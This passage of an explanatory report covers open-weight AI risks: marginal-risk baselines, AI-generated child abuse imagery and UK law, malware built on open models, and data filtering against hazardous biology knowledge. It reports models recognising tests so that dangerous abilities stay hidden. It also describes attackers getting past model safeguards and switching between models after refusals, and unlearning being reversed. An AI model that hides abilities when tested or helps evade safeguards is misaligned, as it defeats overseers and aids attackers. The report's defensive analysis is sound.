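Moving baselines also affect closed models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, refer in their safety policies to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. An open-weight release could therefore give several companies a reason to lower their safeguards at the same time. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline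 lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How small increases add up

Even if every developer measures correctly and each release adds little risk, the total risk can still grow a great deal. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100 and each of ten releases raises the current level by 5%. The risk is 105 after the first release, 110.25 after the second and about 163 after the tenth, although every developer could truthfully report an increase of 5%. A rule limiting each developer to a 5% increase over the current level would have allowed all ten releases, while a limit of 25% above the original level would have blocked the fifth.

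If developers released twice as often and each release added 2.5% to the risk, every release would look safer, but twenty of them would still raise the risk by 64%. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection and proposes limiting how fast risk rises over time. It criticizes the use of marginal risk as an industry-wide standard more than any one company's decision.

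A reader replied that risks from different developers can overlap, giving an example in which two reckless developers create an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and a third raises it only to 89.3%. The author agreed that the post's original calculation was too simple. Similarly, if ten open-weight models give the same help to the same attackers, the last nine add very little misuse risk, and the 63% does not follow. The invented example fits a series in which each model goes slightly further than the last, which is roughly how open-weight models have progressed. It also assumes that defences stay the same, but better ones could slow or reverse the rise in risk.

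A percentage increase in risk is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But developers seldom know the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe, which is one reason they prefer comparisons.

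Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold can account for absolute risk because it does not depend on what rivals have released. But it protects against gradual growth only if it stays fixed, and outsiders cannot check that. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. A published threshold would have made the decision on gpt-oss much easier to judge and to compare with decisions about later models.

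### Tests of later models

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with a reported pre-release test of adversarial fine-tuning. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested privately. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, points out that developers measure safety against their own standards and are not obliged to publish the results.

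Others besides OpenAI now support such tests. In a framework that Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They use risk zones to guide release decisions and would demand the most thorough testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. They also want developers to test again after any important change, such as to the training data or the tools a model can use.

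Cost may be one obstacle to this kind of testing. Kimi K3 has about 23 times as many weights as the larger gpt-oss model, which makes it far more expensive to fine-tune. Outside researchers can do some of the testing, as Anthropic's did when they removed GLM-5.3's restrictions and tested the resulting model. But outsiders usually get the weights only when the public does, which is too late to influence the release.

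Tests of unaltered models can still reveal a problem. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" in an outside assessment. An attacker would hardly need to remove refusals from such a model, so the more important question is how much its skills could improve with further training.

The open-weight models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. In OpenAI's test, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a strong closed model on AISI's simulated networks. The two tests used different networks, so the results do not show how much open models have improved. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that open models will fail because of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss, such as poor planning and clumsy use of tools.

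The change in biology is harder to judge. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology before it released gpt-oss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several other companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Some open-weight models may by now have reached the level at which companies added those safeguards. The best of them score well above the closed models of 2025 on a general index, but that index does not measure biological skill, and a developer can limit what a model learns about biology.

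Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues find that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. A developer repeating OpenAI's procedure today would have to make sure that a low score reflected the model's ability and not just its behaviour during the test.

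## Image generators and sexual abuse images

People already use image generators, which produce pictures or videos from a written description, to make sexual abuse images of children and sexual images of adults who have not consented. This harm is documented, whereas most of the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from tests of what a model could help someone do. Some popular image generators, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, are open-weight, while others, such as Midjourney, are closed.

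### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The longest-running figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit legally allowed to view and assess child sexual abuse material so that it can get it taken down. Its analysts search for this material and check reports from the public. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that were criminal under British law. A separate count of 82 covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images, which fall under a different law.

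The total was 14% higher than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Alongside this modest rise, there was a large shift from still images to video. The table's figures for still images in 2024 and 2025 are the IWF's totals minus the videos.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
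| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the newest count |

The IWF's *Number of AI videos of child sexual abuse increases sharply* (2025) reports 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

The newest count covers only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. A release from the IWF (2026) also reports a higher total for the half-year than for the whole previous year. The increase looks larger because 2025 was a low year for still images, perhaps because offenders had turned to video, so 2024 is a fairer comparison. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 80% above that of 2024.

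Changes in the count do not directly measure changes in how much material exists. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what people report. Growth also depends on the unit counted. Reports containing realistic AI material rose by 154% in 2025, from 193 to 491, while the number of images and videos rose by only 14%. One report can lead analysts to a large collection, so a few such finds can greatly change the yearly total of images and videos.

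The true amount is almost certainly higher. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that its analysts cannot see what people keep on their own devices or share over encrypted networks. They can also mistake AI images for photographs. Often they know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened. As generators improve, analysts may count more AI images of unfamiliar children as photographs.

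AI material still accounts for a small share of the child sexual abuse reports the IWF confirms. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, according to a British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the 491 with realistic AI imagery made up less than 0.2% of them. The IWF says this material has victims. Much of it shows real children, including survivors of earlier abuse whose pictures offenders have used to train models. Girls appear in 97% of the AI images from 2025 for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

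### Abuse images in a training set

In December 2023, researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of training images from the non-profit LAION. Gizmodo explains that the collection is a list of links to images on the web, with a description of each, and that LAION did not store the images. Developers downloaded the images themselves to train generators. According to Hendrix (2023), the list had more than five billion entries, and developers used it to train models including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

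In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) describes how the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, searched the collection with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the group found 3,226 suspected cases and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is fewer than one suspected case per million links, but the real number was probably higher because PhotoDNA misses new images.

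LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller collection, LAION-400M, while it checked them. It republished LAION-5B in 2024 after removing thousands of links, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports.

It is less clear how much the abuse images contributed to Stable Diffusion's abilities. Hendrix says only that they may have helped generators produce realistic abuse images. The IWF points out that a generator can combine things it has learned separately, so it could produce illegal images even if its training set contained none. Abuse images must still be removed from training sets, because every copy harms the child again. But removal alone does not make a generator safe, so the developer also has to consider what the model can learn from the lawful pictures that remain. Developers of text models face a similar problem when they filter dangerous knowledge out of training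 data.

### Why later fixes did not reach old copies

When LAION cleaned its list, it changed only what future developers would download. Models already trained on the old list kept the same weights, and deleting links does not undo the effect of the images on those weights. Developers can train new models on cleaner data, but a person who wants to make illegal images has a reason to keep using an old model if it has fewer safeguards.

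Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. He also wanted reputable sites to stop offering versions of an older Stable Diffusion model, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards to block them. Withdrawing a model makes it harder for newcomers to find, so this would have helped most in the first weeks after release, before many people had the file.

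Customised versions of image models make the problem worse. Many people who make them publish only a small add-on file that works with the original weights. The IWF warns that these files are very hard to remove because they are easy to pass on and work offline. In December 2025 its analysts examined a single dark-web forum and found 202 models for making abuse images, some of them built to depict identified victims. Members of such a forum can pass files to each other without involving the original model's developer or a hosting site.

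### Variants that depict real people

The best evidence on adults comes from public sites. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the metadata (the information published alongside each file) of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular for sharing image models. They looked for variants made to produce deepfakes, meaning fake images of an identifiable person, and concentrated on variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, another family of open image models.

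Researchers identified almost 35,000 deepfake model variants, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subject of 96% of them. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Metadata cannot show what people did with the files. Many of the descriptions indicated that the variant was meant for non-consensual sexual images, but not all did, and a person's likeness can also be used for satire or fan art. The download total does not measure use, as with altered language models.

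A second study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, drew on more than 230,000 models and 40 million user-made images from Civitai. It also found a significant number of variants that imitate real people, as well as disproportionate growth in sexual and other "not-safe-for-work" content. Together, the two studies suggest that sexual deepfakes are more than a fringe use of open image models.

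The Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and colleagues work, mentions a Civitai policy update in its announcement of their study. A stricter policy can remove public pages and stop new uploads, which matters when one site hosts most of the supply.

### The UK offence on image generators

British law prohibits making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images of children, but until 2026 it had no offence aimed at the altered models that produce them. Parliament tried to close this gap with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April.

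Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The next two sections create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The word "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it is broad enough to cover a file of weights, a small add-on or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

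A person accused of possessing or supplying such a generator has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A hosting site does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know at the time that the file was such a generator and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives sites a strong reason to act on warnings but little reason to search for these files themselves.

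According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise a model to create abuse material and "will not criminalise AI developers". A company that releases a general image model with weak safeguards would therefore probably not commit this offence, even if others later adapt the model for abuse.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets no start date for section 72, so it takes effect on a day that ministers choose. The official text of 25 August 2026 still showed it as not in force. Pandey wrote in October that adapting a model for this purpose was already illegal, but that claim may have been premature.

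The Act will also let ministers authorise suitable organisations to test whether a model can produce abuse images. Without authorisation, a tester could commit the new offence by possessing the generator. The IWF welcomes the power and has offered to carry out tests, but it also notes that no law requires companies to test before release or to share their results. Tests of open-weight models are most useful before release.

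The law has moved faster against people who make sexual deepfakes of adults. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force an offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The offence applies whichever model the person uses. The United States has no federal law that explicitly criminalises generators of child abuse images, according to the IWF, and the European Union is still negotiating one.

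### How much openness explains

Closed services and simple apps also produce sexual images without consent, so open weights account for only part of the harm. But the IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make child abuse images, because the models run on the offender's own machine and no company checks the requests or the results. Members of some dark-web forums advise each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear that the provider could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services to make abuse images.

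This is good evidence that monitoring by a closed service deters some offenders, but weaker evidence about offenders in general. The IWF's observation covers only these forums, whose members care more than most about anonymity. People who misuse a closed service without worrying about detection are less likely to discuss it there.

The growth in video also has more than one possible explanation. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the IWF says they quickly became popular with offenders and may have contributed to the rise. But closed video generators were also available, and the IWF's published totals do not separate material by type of model. A reliable split would be hard to produce because offenders can often remove the information that identifies the model.

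Many people who misuse image generators never handle a model file. In 2025 the IWF found companion sites that offered criminal images alongside sexual chats with simulated child characters, and members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. "Nudify" apps, which make fake nude images from ordinary photographs, also became able to produce video. Such services look closed to their users, but the operator may be running an open-weight model, so an offender who downloads nothing can still be relying on an open release.

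CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. The service received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures include images that may have been altered with ordinary editing software, and they don't identify the tools used, so they don't show how many of the images were made with openly released models.

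Openness probably explains more of the specialised offending, in which people build and trade models of particular victims, than of the casual misuse of apps. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' earlier judgment that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. There is not enough evidence to estimate open models' contribution as a percentage.

Governments can do more about AI services than about downloaded models. Section 248 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the country's online safety law to AI services through regulations. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they present draft regulations first. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes the Act as requiring chatbots such as Grok to protect users from sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, but under section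 248 such duties would come from the regulations. They would fall on companies that provide an AI service over the internet. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home provides no such service, so that person can be prosecuted only for making or possessing the images and, once the new offence is in force, for possessing a generator adapted to make them.

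## Malware that calls a downloadable model

In the summer of 2025, researchers described two malicious programs that used open-weight models to write some of their code during an attack. LAMEHUG sent its requests to a hosting company, which could have refused them. PromptLock called a model that the attacker would run, so no AI company could have blocked its requests.

### LAMEHUG and a hosted Qwen model

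CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, discovered LAMEHUG in attacks on the country's security and defence sector. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by SSSCIP, the government service that runs the team, reports that the attackers took over an email account, posed as a ministry official and sent government bodies an archive containing the program. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

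On an infected computer, LAMEHUG recorded the hardware, running programs and network connections. It then searched common folders for documents and sent copies to the attackers. To do this, it used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model for programming, through Hugging Face's API. According to CERT-UA, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the program contained fixed descriptions of the tasks, which the model turned into commands. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, adds that these were one-line Windows commands.

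The model therefore contributed little that a competent programmer could not have written in advance. IBM's X-Force security team points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* that the method could let attackers change tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, which might also make the program harder to detect. But LAMEHUG made little use of this flexibility because its descriptions were fixed. The attackers also did not need to remove the model's safety training, since listing hardware and copying documents are ordinary tasks for a system administrator.

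### PromptLock and gpt-oss

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware steals or encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET found versions for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis, but had not seen the program used in a real attack.

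PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. A university spokesperson said ESET had picked up the team's sample by mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. The program used gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared ten collections of files for each, with ten sensitive files among several hundred harmless ones. They assumed that the attacker had already got the program onto the machine. From then on, gpt-oss wrote the code, picked out valuable files, decided whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note.

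The larger gpt-oss model identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. Both almost always chose the kind of attack the researchers considered right for the machine. On the company server, encryption succeeded in 90% of runs with the larger model and 80% with the smaller, but the smaller model followed the intended encryption method in only one of its eight successful runs. An attacker could work around most of these errors, though a few might make the files impossible to restore in exchange for a ransom.

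The researchers left the models' safety training in place and asked them for one step at a time. The larger model often refused to write code that would display the contents of sensitive files, and completed this step in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model completed it in at least 90% of runs. In a run that the researchers monitored closely, the larger model refused this step, so the ransom note lacked personal details, but the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files.

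The code differed in every run, which would make it harder for security software to recognise. Raz and colleagues also report that the program caused little of the disk and processor activity that usually reveals ransomware. That finding is weaker because it comes from a single run that encrypted only nine files. The program also could not spread to other computers or gain extra privileges. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the prototype would not work outside the laboratory.

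Raz and colleagues say they chose open-weight models partly because providers of closed ones block requests related to ransomware and can suspend the account. Price was probably not the main reason. A complete attack would have cost about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, one of OpenAI's closed models, while the paper cites average ransom payments of more than $2 million.

### Who could have cut off the model

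ESET wrote that PromptLock used gpt-oss "locally". Here the word means that the attacker does not depend on an AI company's service, and the model does not have to run on the victim's computer. SecurityWeek judged that typical networks would be unlikely to meet the program's requirements, but ESET explained, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that an attacker could connect the victim's network to a remote server with the model already loaded. The New York researchers used a similar arrangement, with gpt-oss on a separate machine with two professional graphics cards.

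| Party | LAMEHUG | PromptLock, if criminals had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Alibaba could not recall the weights | OpenAI could not recall the weights |
| Company running the model | Hugging Face could block the account | There is no such company |
| Company renting out the attacker's server | It has no control over the model | It could shut down the server if it learned of the attack |
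| Victim's network staff | They could block Hugging Face's API | They could block connections to unknown servers |

Blocking the account LAMEHUG used would have stopped copies of the malware that relied on it, but the attackers could have opened another account or moved to a different host. They could also have run the model themselves, since it needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per weight.

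Potential victims have more lasting options. Raz and colleagues recommend allowing connections only to approved AI providers and planting decoy files that raise an alarm when a program opens them. Restricting connections would stop PromptLock's calls to a private server, but it might let through LAMEHUG's requests to Hugging Face at a company whose staff use that service.

### Confirmed attacks in 2026

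Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. It rates 146 as confirmed, which requires evidence such as a provider's records or malware that calls a language model. AI carried out at least part of the attack in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026, compared with 13 of the 80 from 2025.

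These figures cannot show how often attackers choose open-weight models, because reports name the model in only 119 cases. A count of named models would also be biased toward closed models. The provider of a closed model can find misuse in its own records and report it, but misuse of a privately run model usually becomes known only if someone recovers the malware or finds the attacker's server.

The best-documented recent use of open models came to light because hackers left their AI systems exposed on public web servers. The security company CrowdStrike described four such groups in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's coverage, says the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models.

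One group, working in Spanish and English, broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. It used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8 but also with a DeepSeek model. The other two groups were less skilled and relied on publicly available tools, but also got into several targets.

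This confirms that attackers used open-weight models, but it doesn't show that they needed them. They used Claude for much of the work, and it is unclear whether the groups ran DeepSeek's weights themselves or called a hosted service. If they used a service, its operator could have blocked their access, as Hugging Face could have blocked LAMEHUG's.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for developing malware. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as more staff or new government orders.

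### Warnings from security companies

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects unskilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, went further in November, saying that "frontier capability is available to anyone" without guardrails because open-weight models have nearly caught up (quoted in Stokel-Walker).

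The four cases from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, support the first warning better than the second. The two less skilled groups succeeded with simple tools, and CrowdStrike concluded that complex engineering is not the main barrier to a large AI-run campaign. But the attackers almost always used older models, and they exploited common security failings that the victims could have prevented. People also did some of the early probing before handing over to AI.

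A wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026 is even weaker evidence. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), an essay in which Lambert reconsiders his earlier position, describes the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. His best guess is that more people are now working to repair the internet's software, and he takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. The number of published flaws does not measure attacks with open models, because defenders also find and report flaws.

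### What monitoring stopped and what it missed

Closed models have also made large campaigns possible. In mid-2025, one person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from 17 organisations and demand ransoms from them, some above $500,000. Over about three months, the attacker let the model search for passwords, break into networks and analyse the stolen records. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that August. According to SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), the company stepped in only after the attacker had done serious damage.

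The provider's monitoring stopped this campaign only after it had begun. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private server, no provider would have been watching, and the campaign could have continued until the police or a victim's security team intervened. The public might also never have learned that AI was involved.

The four groups from 2026 are a more recent test of monitoring. All of them got past the safeguards of the models they used, although the simple attacks that Anthropic's researchers used against GLM-5.3 had failed on Claude. CrowdStrike learned of the groups' activity from servers the groups had left exposed. Anthropic may have banned some of their accounts, but if so, too late to protect the organisations they broke into.

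The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through an intermediary service in China, which probably made it harder for Anthropic to identify the real user. The group also had other AI tools ready as a fallback. CrowdStrike found that attackers combined several models to exploit differences between their safeguards. An open-weight model can therefore help an attacker even when it is weaker than Claude, because the attacker can switch to it after a refusal or a ban.

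### Whether open models caught up on schedule

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through AISI's small test network. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months, so an open-weight model should have been able to do the same by October or November.

A model with downloadable weights could very probably handle the April network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three newer networks. Since Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably handle the April network too. This evidence is indirect, because the newer networks may require different skills. Success on a test network also does not show how a model would fare against a security team that notices the attack and responds.

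GLM-5.3's 12% success rate in Anthropic's tests on known browser flaws is for a single attempt, and an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model may solve some problems almost every time and others never. Known flaws also usually have fixes available, so these attacks would mainly threaten people who have not updated their browsers.

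### Who gains most from open models

There is a good argument that open-weight models help criminals and terrorists more than states. An intelligence agency already has skilled programmers, whereas a small group can use a model to do work it could not otherwise do. Raz and colleagues add that automation could make attacks on small victims profitable, because ransomware gangs would no longer need a person to handle each one.

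*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a project on how malicious non-state groups could obtain AI and whether existing arms-control rules could help. Lopez Conte warned in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) that the risk from these groups is growing and that policy has not kept pace.

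The cases so far only partly support this. The two less skilled groups that CrowdStrike studied broke into real targets, including government websites, but most of the models in its investigation were closed. LAMEHUG, the clearest case of malware built around an open model, probably came from a state group. The strongest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so a small group would probably have to rent it or pay for a hosted service, and another company could then intervene. This will be less of an obstacle if small models continue to catch up with the strongest ones.

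Terrorism is harder to assess because there has not yet been a major AI-enabled attack to study. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen.

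## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can filter the training data, removing texts about dangerous material before training to try to keep the model from learning it. The effect of filtering stays with the weights after release, so a downloader who wants the missing knowledge has to find it elsewhere and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained language models from scratch with and without texts on the biology most relevant to weapons. They then tested how hard it was to teach the filtered models the missing material.

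### How the filter worked

The first stage of the filter used a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which another language model had picked out of about 15,000 research papers that experts considered relevant to biological threats. The filter treated any document with at least two of these terms as suspect. Looking up words takes little compute, and this step cleared more than 90% of the documents.

In one test, the word list found 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. So the team added a second stage, which used a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents to decide which of the flagged ones to remove. Even when the team used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

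The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the second stage and dropped every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a short final phase that included many scientific papers. The weak version did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the fragments a language model splits text into. The filtered models reached that total by training on some documents more than once to replace those removed.

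### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which they never showed the model the four options together and checked which answer it rated most likely.

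| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They stayed roughly ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one reading test.

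The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject. For comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a fairly weak model, which is easier than keeping it out of a model that was trained on far more text and is better at reasoning.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

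Removing refusals is quick because the knowledge is still in the weights and one change in behaviour covers many subjects. Training a model on one subject does not teach it the facts of another, so someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply text on each subject and train until the model has absorbed the text.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, going through the collection twice. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights after a small batch of text, and covered 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The team describes the filtered models as resistant throughout, and more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

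Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not bring the hazardous knowledge back either, but it quickly undid the protections added after training. Filtering therefore also helps companies that might otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

The cost to a determined attacker is still low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that this would cost an attacker who already had suitable texts less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands.

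They expect the texts to be the harder part. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A better collection might require expert help that few attackers could get. This is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how the effort spent on such a collection affects the result. Also, only one person would have to make the effort, because a restored copy can spread in the same way as copies without safety training.

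### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it from scratch to benefit from filtering. Unlearning is an attempt to remove selected knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model until its internal activity on a hazardous subject resembles random noise, while trying to preserve its activity on other subjects. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern.

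Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. The developer typically simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to reduce their effect.

These methods can look as good as filtering until someone changes the weights. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test. But in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. AISI reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that undoing current tamper-resistant fine-tuning methods takes minutes.

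Tse and colleagues cite a case where training on as few as ten examples, unrelated to the removed subject, undid an unlearning method. Those examples could not have taught the model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is good evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it.

Circuit breaking can still be useful on top of filtering. Models with both withstood some attacks, including prompts that contained sample questions and answers, better than models with either alone.

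O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added these versions to the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER* by suppressing knowledge during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. First they filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as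 much medical text as a model of the same size trained with filtering alone.

### Whether filtering works better in larger models

The language models in these experiments are far smaller than Kimi K3. In 2026, several research teams trained models of different sizes to test whether filtering works better or worse as models get larger.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, again using medicine as the substitute. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. When single tokens are filtered, an article about growing vegetables that mentions food poisoning stays in the collection, but the model does not learn from the medical words.

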